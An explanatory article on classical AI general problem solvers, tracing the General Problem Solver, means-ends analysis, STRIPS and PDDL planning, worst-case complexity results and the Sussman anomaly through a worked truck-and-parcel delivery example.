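# General problem solvers in classical AI, from the General Problem Solver to modern planners, SAT solvers and theorem provers

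## How a problem is separated from the program that solves it

A general problem solver in classical artificial intelligence is a program that keeps its method of search or inference separate from the description of the problem. A person writes this description, called the problem specification, which defines the possible situations, the actions or constraints that apply in them, and what counts as success. The solver reads the specification and searches for a solution, or for a proof that none exists. A person can retarget the solver, which means giving it a different goal, by changing the specification and leaving the solver's code alone.

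This line of work started in 1957 with the General Problem Solver of Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon. Several families of programs have since taken the same approach. Planners search for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. SAT solvers search for an assignment of true or false to each variable that satisfies a logical formula, and constraint solvers search for values that satisfy a set of constraints. First-order theorem provers try to derive a conjecture from axioms. Soar, an architecture from the 1980s, treats every task as search. *LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning* (Gestrin and Seipp, 2026) lists logistics, scheduling, robotics and formal verification among the uses of planners.

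McCarthy and Hayes (1969) gave an early philosophical statement of the separation in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*. They divided intelligence into an "epistemological" part, the representation of the world from which a solution follows, and a "heuristic" part, the mechanism that finds the solution and decides what to do. They also sketched a program with hardly any heuristic part. A person would find a strategy and prove that it reaches its goal, and the program would check the proof. But they granted that the two parts interact.

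Modern solvers are general only within a class of problems. *Model-free, Model-based, and General Intelligence* (Geffner, 2018) reports that programs of the 1960s and 1970s tended to fail on cases their programmers had not foreseen, and that from the 1980s research moved towards algorithms for well-defined mathematical tasks. A planner must handle any planning problem and a SAT solver any propositional formula, but neither accepts the other's input. Even within one class, the search may be less independent of its goal than the definition suggests. A solver may be fast because the people who built it knew which problems it would be given, even if its code never mentions parcels or chess pieces.

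### A truck, a parcel and six states

Most of the vocabulary comes from search through states. A state contains all the information needed to predict what an action will do and to decide whether the goal holds. An action turns one state into another. A goal test checks whether a state meets the goal, and a solution is a sequence of actions that leads from the start state to a state that passes the test. *State Spaces*, a section of Poole and Mackworth's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* (2023), states the assumptions that the agent knows which state it is in and that its actions have known, certain effects. The textbook uses a delivery robot as an example and notes that the model leaves out the robot's battery level and the colour of the floor, which means the modeller is treating both as irrelevant.

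A smaller delivery problem can serve as an example for every kind of solver. A truck and a parcel start at place A. The parcel must end at B, and the truck must end back at A. Five facts describe any situation: truck at A, truck at B, parcel at A, parcel at B, parcel in truck. There are six actions: two drives, two loads and two unloads. Loading requires the truck and the parcel to be in the same place, and unloading puts the parcel down wherever the truck is. The five facts have 32 combinations of true and false, but only six make sense, since the truck has two possible positions and the parcel three. The shortest plan has four steps: load, drive, unload, drive back.

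A solver given only the specification can find this plan by building a search tree. The start state is the root, and each possible action adds a branch. If every state has B successors, the tree has B^D branches at depth D, and this exponential growth is the basic difficulty with search. The truck can start by driving or loading. Of the ten possible sequences of four actions, only one reaches the goal. Many of the others go back and forth between the same few states, so a solver should record the states it has already reached and not expand them again.

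Remembering states helps only while there are few of them. With twenty parcels and a truck large enough to hold them all, the specification grows to 62 facts and 82 actions, which still fit on a page or two, but the number of states grows to 2 × 3^20, about seven billion.

Blind search takes the states in some fixed order, for example all those one step from the start, then all those two steps away. Heuristic search uses an estimate of the remaining cost to the goal and tries promising states first. One crude estimate counts the goal facts that do not yet hold. It is domain-independent, which is to say that one fixed procedure computes it from any specification in the language; a domain-specific heuristic would contain something that a person or a learning program had worked out about parcel delivery in particular. (A domain is a family of problems with the same kinds of objects and actions.)

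The crude estimate works badly even on this problem. It is 1 in the start state, because the truck is already where it must end and the parcel is not. Loading the parcel leaves it at 1, and driving to B raises it to 2, because the truck is then out of place too. The estimate falls only after that, to 1 when the parcel is unloaded and to 0 when the truck drives back. A program that accepted only actions that lower the estimate would therefore never leave the start state.

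Best-first search avoids that trap by keeping a queue of all the states it has generated and returning to the less promising ones when the better ones fail to reach the goal. Greedy best-first search ranks the queue by the estimate alone and tends to find a plan quickly. A* adds the cost of the path so far to the estimate. If the estimate never exceeds the true remaining cost (an "admissible" heuristic), A* returns a lowest-cost plan (Chen, Verma and colleagues, *AI Planning*, 2024).

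A solver is sound if it returns only correct answers, and complete if it finds an answer whenever there is one, given enough time and memory. *Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning* (2026) lists completeness as one advantage of best-first search over "real-time" search, in which the program must always continue from a neighbour of its current state and can run into a dead end.

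These guarantees come from the search procedure, so they can hold even when the heuristic is bad. Gestrin and Seipp relied on this when they had language models write heuristics for an existing planner, whose plans stayed correct whatever the generated code computed. Completeness, however, can depend on the heuristic. Planners mark a dead end with an estimate of infinity, and a search that discards such states will miss a solution if the heuristic has marked a solvable state by mistake.

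### A generator and a test

In their Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976), Newell and Simon proposed a definition of a problem that fits all these systems. To state a problem is to designate a test for solutions and a generator of candidates, and to solve it is to generate a candidate that passes the test. They offered this as an answer to a puzzle in Plato's *Meno* about how anyone can look for a thing without already knowing what it is. Their answer was that the searcher only needs to be able to recognise it. In the truck problem, the goal is the test, and applying the six actions from the start state generates the candidates.

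A test is often much easier to find than a good generator. Chess has a simple test for victory, checkmate, but nobody had a generator of winning moves. Newell and Simon also pointed out that if solutions were scattered at random among the candidates, no generator could do better than chance. Selective search needs a pattern in the space of candidates and a program that can detect and use it.

Their example of a good generator is one that solves the equation AX + B = CX + D. A poor program would try one number after another for X. A better program compares the equation with the target form, X alone on the left, and removes the differences by subtracting CX from both sides, then subtracting B, then dividing by A − C. Each step uses the difference that remains and a rule that holds for all such equations (do the same to both sides). Every step leads toward the solution, so the search tree never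 branches.

The efficient algebra program uses its goal at every step, and part of the test has moved into the generator. A solver's code can stay independent of the goal, but its behaviour depends heavily on the goal, and in a good solver it does so from the first move. Calling a solver "general" therefore means that the goal enters through the specification, from which a fixed procedure extracts guidance while the program runs, rather than through a programmer who had that goal in mind beforehand.

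Someone also has to supply the generator. In the truck example, a person chose the five facts and the six actions, and that choice already left out nearly everything else about trucks. Newell and Simon admitted that researchers were still working out how a system could create its own problem space and moves for a new situation.

### Three degrees of retargeting

Retargeting comes in degrees, according to how much a person has to rewrite.

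The smallest change is a new goal in the same domain, for example that the parcel must now go from B to A, or that the truck may stay where it finishes. In the planning formalism of *Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning*, a problem instance supplies a set of objects, an initial state and a goal, so a user can change the delivery by editing these, without changing the description of driving and loading.

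Describing a new domain in the same language takes more work. To stack blocks instead of delivering parcels, a person must define new facts (which block is on which) and new actions, with their conditions and effects. The solver still does not change. Chen and colleagues consider this the main practical attraction of planning languages such as PDDL, the field's standard notation, because users can model a problem without having to write a solver for it.

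The largest change is to a problem that the language cannot express. Suppose the dispatcher wants a proof that delivery is possible however many parcels there are. A finite list of facts about particular parcels cannot express this, so a planner that takes such a list is no use here. The dispatcher needs a logic with quantifiers ("for every parcel") and a different solver.

A translation can turn a problem that would otherwise need a new language into a new domain for an existing solver. Geffner describes one for goal recognition, in which an observer watches an agent's first moves and must infer which of several goals it has. An ordinary planner has no built-in way to represent observation, but a wrapper program can call it twice for each candidate goal, once for the lowest-cost plan that agrees with the observed moves and once for the lowest-cost plan that departs from them. The wrapper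 then converts the cost differences into probabilities. The planner's code does not change, but a person had to devise the translation.

The main question about any of these systems is what a person must rewrite for a new goal, for a new domain and for a new kind of problem. The second is who did the work that makes the search fast enough after that rewriting.

### What the input languages cost in the worst case

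Complexity theory limits what anyone can expect from a solver that accepts every problem its language can express. It measures the time or memory needed for the worst input of each size. For planning, the standard result comes from Bylander's *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (1994). STRIPS is a planning language from 1971 in which each action lists its preconditions, the facts it makes true, and the facts it makes false, much as in the truck example.

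| Input language | Question for the solver | Worst-case cost |
|---|---|---|
| Propositional satisfiability | Does some choice of true and false make the formula true? | NP-complete |
| Finite constraint problems | Can every variable take a value from its finite list without breaking a constraint? | NP-complete |
| STRIPS planning, with every action listed | Does any sequence of actions lead from the start to the goal? | PSPACE-complete |
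| First-order validity | Is the formula true under every interpretation of its symbols? | Semi-decidable |

A problem is in NP if a proposed solution is quick to check, where "quick" means in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input's size (polynomial time). NP-complete problems are the hardest of these: every problem in NP translates into each of them in polynomial time, so a fast method for one would yield a fast method for all, and nobody has found one or proved that none exists. PSPACE contains the problems that a program can solve in a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and the PSPACE-complete ones are again the hardest in the class. First-order validity is semi-decidable because some procedure confirms every valid formula in finite time, while no procedure can also halt on every invalid one, as Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936. (The "complete"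 in these names has nothing to do with a complete solver.)

Bylander's proof explains why planning is in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. With n facts there are at most 2^n states, and a shortest plan never visits a state twice, so it has fewer than 2^n steps. Such a plan may be far too long to write down, but a program can decide whether one exists without storing it. The program tries every possible state as a midpoint and checks each half in the same way, splitting again until only single steps remain. This can take an extremely long time, but the program holds only about n states in memory at any moment.

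Bylander showed that planning is as hard as any problem in PSPACE by translating Turing machines into planning problems. The facts in each problem record the symbol in each tape cell, the position of the machine's head and its internal state. Three actions carry out each step of the machine, and the goal is that the machine accepts its input, so a plan exists exactly when the machine accepts. The actions need no more than two positive preconditions and two effects. The proof depends on actions that can make facts false. If actions can only make facts true, no shortest plan needs more steps than there are facts, and planning becomes NP-complete.

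Such results depend on details of the language. Geffner notes that planning becomes NP-complete when the plan's length is fixed in advance. Chen and colleagues point out that its complexity rises to EXPSPACE-complete (exponential memory) when actions contain variables, as in "load any parcel at any place", because a short description can then stand for an enormous list of individual actions.

The exact complexity of planning is still unknown for one small class of problems, in which every action has one precondition and one effect. This class is known to be NP-hard (at least as hard as anything in NP) but may be no harder. *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS¹₁* (Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues, 2026) uses a SAT solver to search for the problems in this class whose shortest plans are longest. The maximum is 29 steps with five facts and 39 with six, and the proof for six took about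 two weeks on one processor core. The truck problem also has five facts but needs only four steps.

That contrast is a reason not to read too much into the table. Every action in the truck problem has at most two preconditions, all positive, and exactly two effects, so the problem falls inside the fragment that Bylander proved PSPACE-complete. Yet if there is one truck with enough room and all the roads are open, it is easy to decide whether a plan exists, because the truck can fetch and deliver each parcel in turn, then drive to its required final location. The bound is so much worse because it covers everything the language can express, including simulations of Turing machines. *Introduction to AI Planning* (2024) also notes that worst-case results may reveal very little about the average case, or about the problems likely to come up in a particular domain. Theorem provers have the worst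 bound in the table and still find many proofs in seconds, so which problems are hard in practice largely has to be determined by experiment.

Unless PSPACE-complete problems are far easier than almost everyone believes, no single procedure is fast on every specification, so a solver that is fast on the problems people pose must exploit something those problems have in common. Bylander called his results "not encouraging for domain-independent planning". He found restricted cases that can be solved in polynomial time, but they seemed to need different algorithms, and restricting the language enough to guarantee speed would have destroyed the planner's generality. He expected researchers to study many special planning problems and ways to encode each one for a general planner. The solver's code would then stay general, and people would put the special knowledge into the specification.

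## The General Problem Solver and means-ends analysis

The General Problem Solver (GPS) grew out of the Logic Theorist, a program that Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote to prove theorems from Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*. The theorems belong to the sentential calculus, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "implies". According to KubeDojo's *The Logic Theorist and GPS*, Newell and Simon simulated the program by hand in late 1955 and early 1956, before it ran on a computer, and it was presented publicly in September 1956. The Logic Theorist worked backwards from a theorem, looking for an axiom or an earlier theorem that would yield it. Its methods, such as substituting one expression for another or chaining two implications, were specific to logic, so a programmer would have had to replace them to make the program solve anything else.

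The designers also meant GPS to explain how people solve problems. *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* (Newell, Shaw and Simon, 1958) said that a theory of problem solving should predict how a solver performs on a given task and explain the processes behind the performance. The first version of GPS ran on JOHNNIAC, a computer with 4,096 words of memory. *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (Newell and Simon, 1958) gave an early account of the program, and *A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2* (Newell, 1963) later gave the fullest description of its internals. By then GPS had outgrown JOHNNIAC and moved to machines with about eight times the memory.

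### Transform, reduce, apply

Means-ends analysis, the method at the centre of GPS, compares the present situation with the desired one and looks for an action that tends to remove the difference. If the action cannot be carried out yet, creating the conditions for it becomes a new goal. GPS does this with three types of goal that call one another:

- **Transform A into B.** GPS matches the two objects part by part. If it finds no difference, the goal is achieved. Otherwise it sets up a goal to reduce the difference, and when that yields a changed object A′, it sets up another to transform A′ into B.
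- **Reduce difference D between A and B.** GPS looks D up in a "table of connections", which lists the operators (the actions or rules) considered relevant to each difference. It takes the next one it has not tried, runs a quick feasibility test, and sets up a goal to apply it.
- **Apply operator Q to A.** GPS matches A against the condition of Q. If A fits, Q produces a new object. If not, GPS sets up a goal to reduce the difference between A and the condition, then tries Q again on the result.

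The truck problem shows how the goals nest. Suppose a person supplies three differences, hardest first: the parcel is not at its destination, the parcel is not in the truck, and the truck is in the wrong place. The table connects these to unloading, loading and driving respectively. GPS would compare the start with the goal, find that the parcel is not at B, and try to unload it there. Unloading requires the parcel to be in the truck and the truck to be at B. GPS would handle the harder difference first by loading the parcel, then drive the truck to B and unload. The goal also requires the truck to be at A, so the plan ends with a drive from B to A.

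The crude heuristic in the previous section, which counted unsatisfied goal facts, gave no reason to load the parcel. Means-ends analysis does, because loading makes unloading possible, but it relies on a table and an ordering that somebody wrote for parcel delivery.

### A logic problem in ten goals

Newell's guide traces a complete run in which GPS turns R.(-P⊃Q) into (Q∨P).R. The dot means "and", ∨ means "or", the minus sign means "not" and ⊃ means "implies". The letters A and B in the rules stand for any expression.

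| Goal | What GPS attempts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Transform R.(-P⊃Q) into (Q∨P).R | Finds a difference in position |
| 2 | Reduce that difference | Selects A.B → B.A |
| 3 | Apply the rule | (-P⊃Q).R |
| 4 | Transform (-P⊃Q).R into (Q∨P).R | Finds a different connective in the left part |
| 5 | Reduce that difference | Selects A⊃B → -A∨B |
| 6 | Apply the rule to the left part | (P∨Q).R |
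| 7 | Transform (P∨Q).R into (Q∨P).R | Finds a difference in position in the left part |
| 8 | Reduce that difference | Selects A∨B → B∨A |
| 9 | Apply the rule to the left part | (Q∨P).R |
| 10 | Transform (Q∨P).R into (Q∨P).R | Identical |

At Goal 1 the matching routine compares the main connectives, signs and letters of the two formulas and finds them all the same. It then checks the arrangement and finds R on the left in one formula and on the right in the other. The table of connections links this difference to a rule for swapping the two sides, which has an "or" form and an "and" form. GPS rejects the "or" form without setting up a goal for it, because the formula's main connective is "and".

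Some repairs are so routine that GPS makes them without creating goals. To apply A.B → B.A, it substitutes R for A and -P⊃Q for B. In goal 6, it turns -P into a double negative, then simplifies that to P. Newell calls the routines for such repairs "immediate operators".

Every rule in this run works at the first attempt, so the trace shows little of how GPS handles bad choices. GPS had several tests for these, which cut branches off the tree of goals.

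### Which subgoals to abandon

GPS keeps an index of its goals and checks each new goal against it. If a new goal is to transform the same object into the same target as an earlier one, GPS drops it as a duplicate. When a goal recurs for a different purpose, GPS may keep both copies and let each use the other's results. It also compares every new object with those already derived from the same starting point.

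GPS also tests for difficulty, pursuing a reduce goal only if the goal's difference is easier than that of a related earlier goal, usually the one it is meant to serve or the one whose result led to it. This is because a subgoal should be easier than the whole problem. In logic, one way to compare two differences is to look first at how deep in the formula they occur, since changing a small part counts as easier than changing the whole. If the depths are equal, GPS uses an ordering written by a person. Goal 5 above passes on depth and Goal 8 on the ordering. In a longer trace in *General Problem Solver (A. Newell & H. Simon)*, GPS rejects Goal 9 because it is no easier than Goal 6, then gives up the rule it was trying and turns to another.

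With this test, whether GPS solves the truck problem depends on how a person ranks the differences by difficulty. If the person ranks the truck's position as the hardest difference, GPS treats moving the truck to B as harder than delivering the parcel, so it rejects the move as a subgoal. There is no other way to deliver the parcel, so GPS fails, although only the ranking has changed and the problem, the actions and the search code are the same.

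The 1963 version of GPS could return to goals it had rejected. When an attempt failed, it could pick an untried or unfinished goal from elsewhere in the tree and pursue it, regardless of why it had stopped before, until it reached a limit on effort or depth. This could save the delivery but required more search. There was also no settled way to measure difficulty. Newell had programmed three measures, each prompted by particular situations, and found none "appreciably better than the others".

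### Missionaries and cannibals

GPS-2-2 had one other finished task, a river-crossing puzzle. Three missionaries and three cannibals must cross in a boat that holds two people, and cannibals may not outnumber missionaries on any bank where missionaries are present. At the start, the obvious difference from the goal is that everyone is on the left bank. The relevant operators move people to the right bank, so a missionary and a cannibal might row across first.

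The next crossing cannot start because the boat is on the right bank. Getting it back becomes a subgoal, but someone has to row. If the same two people return, they recreate the starting position, and the next goal, transforming that position into the final one, duplicates Goal 1. GPS can detect and drop the duplicate, but it still has to find another way to return the boat. The cannibal cannot return alone, because three cannibals would then outnumber two missionaries on the left bank. The missionary can return alone, which leaves one cannibal on the right bank as the only progress after two crossings.

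Later the puzzle requires a move that looks worse. The shortest solution has eleven crossings, and the sixth takes two people back to the left. A solver that judges its position by how many people remain there has no reason to prefer that move; it gets through because the rules have eliminated the alternatives. (Saul Amarel's reformulations of the puzzle in 1968 showed how much of the difficulty comes from the way it is written down.)

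Newell also used the puzzle to study people. Subjects who moved physical pieces often remembered only the starting position, the current one and the one they had just left. To imitate them, Newell wrote a separate top-level routine that worked from the current position and undid a move if it broke the rules. A solver with such a short memory can recognise when it has gone straight back to the previous position, but it may miss a longer loop. Newell wrote the routine in fairly general terms but had not tried it on any other task.

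### What was general in GPS

GPS-2-2 kept its general machinery in a core of about 4,700 words of memory. The core dealt with objects, operators and differences in the abstract and contained nothing specific to logic or the missionaries and cannibals puzzle. The logic task part took another 2,100 words and the puzzle part 900. GPS-2-2 attempted both kinds of problem with the same core.

Besides describing the problem, however, the task parts contained the differences, the routines that detected them, their ordering by difficulty, the table of connections and the tests that filtered out unpromising operators. About 600 of the 900 words for missionaries and cannibals were program code, including a routine for moving people, because the notation for rewriting formulas did not suit boat trips.

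Giving GPS a new problem in logic therefore only required writing down a new pair of formulas. Adding a new domain was harder, and Newell said it still required "an intimate knowledge of the way GPS works". His example was trigonometric identities, which he chose because they are so similar to logic. Most of the rules could be written in the existing notation, and some of the logic routines could be reused. But the user would need new code for reading and printing formulas, and eventually for comparing them. The user would also need a routine for simplifying sums and products, which had taken about 200 instructions in an earlier version.

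Representation caused trouble even here. GPS could use the rule A(B+C) = AB+AC, which has a fixed number of terms, but could not easily represent the same rule for a sum of any length. Newell set that problem aside by using only fixed lengths. The choice to treat the minus sign as joining two terms or as belonging to one affected the input routine and the repairs that GPS could make automatically. Newell expected chess or various puzzles to be much harder to fit into the program.

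UT Austin's summary *General Problem Solver (GPS)* describes GPS as an attempt at a general mechanism for solving problems in a new area "given domain-specific knowledge about that area". In the 1963 program, that knowledge included most of the advice about what to try first. GPS meets the previous section's requirement that the search code stay the same from one problem to the next, but its problem specification contained much of the solution method.

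### Ernst and Newell widen the representation

George Ernst and Newell tested the limits of GPS experimentally. They kept its problem-solving methods fixed, widened the range of objects, operators and goals that a person could describe to it, and looked at which tasks could then be stated and solved. *Some issues of representation in a general problem solver* (Ernst and Newell, 1967) first reported the work, and a book, *GPS: A Case Study in Generality and Problem Solving*, followed in 1969.

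Earlier versions of GPS had handled three kinds of problem. The book covers eleven:

- missionaries and cannibals
- symbolic integration
- the Tower of Hanoi
- a proof in first-order logic
- a father and his sons crossing a river
- a monkey that must reach some bananas
- a puzzle with three coins
- parsing sentences
- the bridges of Königsberg
- measuring water with jugs
- completing a series of letters

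The Königsberg task is to find a walk that crosses each of seven bridges exactly once. Euler proved in 1736 that no such walk exists, so GPS had no solution to find.

The list is good evidence that one set of methods can work on problems with little in common on the surface. It is weaker evidence of how the program would perform on larger problems, since most of these are puzzles small enough to describe in a few lines. Someone also had to choose the representation for each task and provide guidance that suited the program's methods, and a count of tasks doesn't measure how much help this was.

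The more general GPS could no longer solve some of the logic problems that older versions had solved. Its methods were the same, but its simplified differences gave them less information to guide the search. Such simplification can discard useful information. The 1963 logic routine, for example, could recognise that two formulas contained the same letters in a different arrangement, which pointed directly to the rules for rearranging them. A difference that records only a mismatch at one place in the formula leaves many more rules to try.

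### Weak methods and domain knowledge

Newell generalized this trade-off in a 1969 essay on ill-structured problems. A method that assumes little about a problem applies widely but has little to exploit. Each extra assumption, such as that the problem is a set of linear equations, narrows the method's range and can make it far more powerful. He called general methods "weak methods" and included generate-and-test, hill climbing and heuristic search among them. On this view, GPS was weak because it was general, and better programming would not remove the trade-off.

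In 1960, Hao Wang published a theorem prover that performed much better than the Logic Theorist, as Newell (1983) acknowledges in *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence*. Wang had used results from mathematical logic. The Logic Theorist's defenders replied that they were trying to find out how people solve such problems, not to produce the best possible analysis of the task. That is a fair defense of a psychological theory, but Wang's program was better for anyone who just wanted the proof.

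In the 1970s, the argument moved from mathematical analysis to expertise. Edward Feigenbaum's group at Stanford had built DENDRAL, a program that worked out the structure of molecules from mass-spectrometer data. In a 1977 paper, *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, Feigenbaum argued that a program's power comes mainly from the knowledge it contains about its domain, and that refining the inference procedure matters less. In practice, this meant collecting the rules used by chemists or doctors and spending less effort on a universal search method.

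Some researchers declared that the field had changed its paradigm from search to knowledge, but Newell doubted it. In his 1983 history, where he admits to being a partisan, he observes that the new expert systems still used heuristic search, except where the problems were very easy relative to the knowledge supplied. DENDRAL, for example, generated candidate molecules and tested them against the data. Chess programs also kept improving, and by 1975 the successful ones examined about a million positions per move.

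Newell proposed that an intelligent system conducts two kinds of search. It searches the possible steps towards a solution, which multiply with every choice, and it searches its own memory for knowledge about which step to take. The second search can be fast because a person or a learning process has organised the memory in advance. The table of connections in GPS is a tiny memory of this kind. This seems to me to describe the dispute better than a choice between search and knowledge does, though Feigenbaum is still right on his main practical point, that for hard problems the table may have to be very large and filling it is most of the work. Newell's later architecture, Soar, was an attempt to have a program do some of that work itself.

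### Finding the differences automatically

Another response was to calculate the guidance from the problem. In *A Theory for the Complete Mechanization of a GPS-Type Problem Solver* (1977), Ranan Banerji and Ernst treated the differences, their ordering and the table of connections as parameters that depend on the problem, and studied what makes a good set. A poor set can make a GPS-type solver incomplete as well as slow, because the parameters may rule out every path to a solution. This happens in the truck example when the truck is ranked hardest, provided that the solver never returns to a rejected subgoal.

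A good ordering lets the solver remove the hardest difference first and then leave it alone, so each difference removed leaves an easier problem. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks one at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The first goal should be to get the largest disk to the right peg, because the player can then move all the smaller disks without disturbing it. Similarly, once the parcel is delivered, driving the truck away does not move it.

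A program can look for this property without advice about trucks or disks. It needs a description of what each action changes, like those in STRIPS, whose original planner also used means-ends analysis. It can then search for features that some actions change and others don't, and rank them so that the actions for the easier differences do not disturb the harder ones. Ernst and Goldstein built a program like this and described it in *Mechanical Discovery of Classes of Problem-Solving Strategies* (1982). A person still writes the actions and the goal, but the program works out the differences, which used to take up much of a GPS task part.

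Automatic analysis can find a good ordering only if the problem, as written, has one. The missionaries and cannibals problem does not, at least with the obvious differences. Someone always has to bring the boat back, so correcting its position undoes some of the progress in moving people across. Ranking the boat first does not help either, because every trip that carries people across leaves the boat on the wrong side for the next one.

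## Describing actions to a planner: STRIPS and PDDL

STRIPS, a planner that Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson built at the Stanford Research Institute and published in 1971, used one notation for every domain, whereas GPS needed new program code for each. They intended it for a robot that moved between rooms and pushed boxes. While still programming it, Nilsson and Fikes (1970) explained in *STRIPS* that a simple table or list can hold the state of a puzzle, but representing a robot's surroundings takes many facts about objects, open spaces and walls. They therefore described each state, which they called a world model, as a set of formulas in first-order logic.

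A STRIPS operator has a name with parameters, a precondition formula and two lists. The add list contains what the action makes true, and the delete list contains what may no longer hold afterwards. For example, driving the truck from A to B deletes "truck at A" and adds "truck at B". All other facts stay in the model, since most actions change very little.

Deleting formulas was complicated because some depend on others. If the robot pushes box 1 away from box 2, the formula "box 1 is next to box 2" has to be deleted along with box 1's old position. Nilsson and Fikes let a person name only basic facts, such as positions, in the delete list. STRIPS stored each derived formula with the basic facts behind it, and stopped using the formula once any of those facts was deleted.

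### Proof within a state, search between states

STRIPS used logical proof only within a single world model, to decide whether an operator's precondition held and whether the model satisfied the goal. For these proofs it used QA3, a theorem prover based on resolution (a rule that combines two clauses by cancelling a literal in one against its negation in the other). To move from one model to the next, it used a GPS-style search.

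The prover also found the differences that means-ends analysis needs. To prove a goal, QA3 added its negation to the world model and looked for a contradiction. If it found none after a fixed amount of effort, STRIPS used the clauses derived from the negated goal in the unfinished proof as the difference. It then looked for an operator whose add list would help complete the proof. For example, if the parcel should be at B, the leftover clause is "parcel not at B". Unloading at B adds the fact that contradicts this clause, so the conditions for unloading become the next subgoal. STRIPS worked out the connection between the difference and unloading from the add list, whereas in GPS a person had to write it in a table.

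Cordell Green, who had developed QA3, had earlier used resolution for all of the planning. His formulas carried an extra term for the state, so a rule for driving might read "if the truck is at x in state s, it is at y in the state drive(x, y, s)". The theorem to prove was that there is a state in which the parcel is at B. A constructive proof produces an expression for that state, with one action nested inside another, and this expression is the plan.

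Nilsson and Fikes had two objections to Green's system. It combined the search for actions with the search for proofs about a single situation, and a general prover, guided mostly by the form of the formulas, was grossly inefficient at doing both together. They considered it a more serious problem that Green needed an axiom for everything an action leaves unchanged, for example that driving a truck does not move a parcel standing in a depot. After each drive, the prover might have to show again that the parcel was still there. Applying operators outside the logic removed these steps and allowed a separate strategy for each kind of search.

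Because of this separation, STRIPS can only query one model at a time, whereas Green's notation can express a claim about all states at once, such as that no sequence of actions puts the truck in two places.

### The modern definition

Later planners kept the two lists and dropped most of the logic. A planning task now consists of a finite set of facts, a set of actions, an initial state and a goal. A state is simply the set of facts that are true, and any fact missing from it is false. Each action *a* has three sets of facts: its preconditions pre(*a*), the facts it adds, add(*a*), and the facts it deletes, del(*a*). The action is applicable in state *s* if *s* contains all of pre(*a*), and it leads to the successor state

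*s*′ = (*s* \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*)

where the backslash means "without". A state satisfies the goal if it contains every goal fact. Vallati, Chrpa and colleagues (2020), in *On the Importance of Domain Model Configuration for Automated Planning Engines*, give the definition in this form. Checking a precondition now means comparing two sets, which is far cheaper than looking for a proof.

### The truck problem in PDDL

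PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, splits a task into two files. The domain file declares the predicates, which are statements with gaps for objects, and the actions. Here is one for parcel delivery:

```
(define (domain delivery)
  (:requirements :strips :typing)
  (:types truck parcel place)
  (:predicates
    (truck-at ?t - truck ?x - place)
    (parcel-at ?p - parcel ?x - place)
    (in ?p - parcel ?t - truck))
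  (:action drive
    :parameters (?t - truck ?x ?y - place)
    :precondition (truck-at ?t ?x)
    :effect (and (not (truck-at ?t ?x)) (truck-at ?t ?y)))
  (:action load
    :parameters (?p - parcel ?t - truck ?x - place)
    :precondition (and (parcel-at ?p ?x) (truck-at ?t ?x))
    :effect (and (not (parcel-at ?p ?x)) (in ?p ?t)))
  (:action unload
    :parameters (?p - parcel ?t - truck ?x - place)
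    :precondition (and (in ?p ?t) (truck-at ?t ?x))
    :effect (and (not (in ?p ?t)) (parcel-at ?p ?x))))
```

Names that begin with a question mark are variables. PDDL has no separate delete list; an effect that starts with "not" does the same work. The problem file names the objects, the initial state and the goal:

```
(define (problem one-parcel)
  (:domain delivery)
  (:objects t1 - truck p1 - parcel a b - place)
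  (:init (truck-at t1 a) (parcel-at p1 a))
  (:goal (and (parcel-at p1 b) (truck-at t1 a))))
```

The shortest plan is the familiar one: load, drive, unload, drive back. To have the parcel waiting in the truck at B instead, a person changes only the last line:

```
  (:goal (and (in p1 t1) (truck-at t1 b))))
```

The same planner now finds a two-step plan, load and drive. Neither file contains anything like GPS's table of connections or its ranking of differences, so there is no advice to revise when the goal changes.

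The domain file still reflects a person's choices. When the truck picks up a parcel, the parcel stops being "at" any place, so driving only has to update the truck's position. In an example from the first PDDL manual, *PDDL* (Ghallab, Howe and colleagues, 1998), the objects in a briefcase instead keep their own locations. Moving the briefcase therefore needs a more complicated effect that also updates the location of every object inside it, and a planner limited to STRIPS-style actions cannot read that domain.

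### Grounding

Most planners begin by grounding the actions, which means replacing their variables with objects in every permitted combination. With one truck, one parcel and two places, the delivery domain yields four drives, two loads and two unloads. That is two more than the six actions in the original description, because the file also permits driving from A to A and from B to B. The extra actions are harmless. Driving from A to A leaves the state unchanged, because the successor rule deletes "truck at A" before adding it again. A precondition that ?x and ?y differ would exclude both actions.

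The number of grounded actions grows with a power of the number of objects. With T trucks, P parcels and N places, the domain has T × N² drive actions, P × T × N load actions and the same number of unload actions. Ten trucks, a hundred parcels and fifty places give 125,000 actions from the same domain file. The exponent depends on how many variables an action has. An action with six variables, each ranging over fifty objects, has more than 15 billion grounded versions.

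Planners can discard versions of an action that could never apply, such as drives between places without a road. In some domains that is not enough. Howe and Dahlman (2002) remark in *A Critical Assessment of Benchmark Comparison in Planning* that the expansion can make a problem unsolvable in practice. Another remedy is to split an action with many variables into several smaller ones. The original STRIPS could avoid some of the expansion by applying an operator with its variables still open, for instance driving from A to an unspecified place, and choosing the place later.

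### The Sussman anomaly

A simple way to use means-ends analysis is to take goals one at a time, but this can cause trouble, as a puzzle with three blocks shows. Block C stands on block A, while A and B stand on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. A block can be moved only if nothing is on top of it.

Suppose the planner begins with "A on B". It moves C to the table and puts A on B. To put B on C, it must then take A off B and put it back afterward, for a total of five moves. If it begins with "B on C", it puts B on C immediately, leaving A under both blocks, and needs seven moves in total. The shortest plan has three moves: C to the table, B onto C, A onto B. The first and last moves serve "A on B", and the middle move serves "B on C". A planner that completes the shortest plan for one goal before considering the other will never find this sequence.

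The puzzle is named after Gerald Sussman, who described it in 1973, and according to Howe and Dahlman it was the standard test for planners for many years. A person could remove the difficulty by adding a third goal, "C on the table", and telling the planner to build the tower from the bottom. The planner could then achieve each goal without undoing the earlier ones. Ernst and Goldstein's program was designed to find this kind of ordering, but the ordering depends on "C on the table", which the original goal leaves out.

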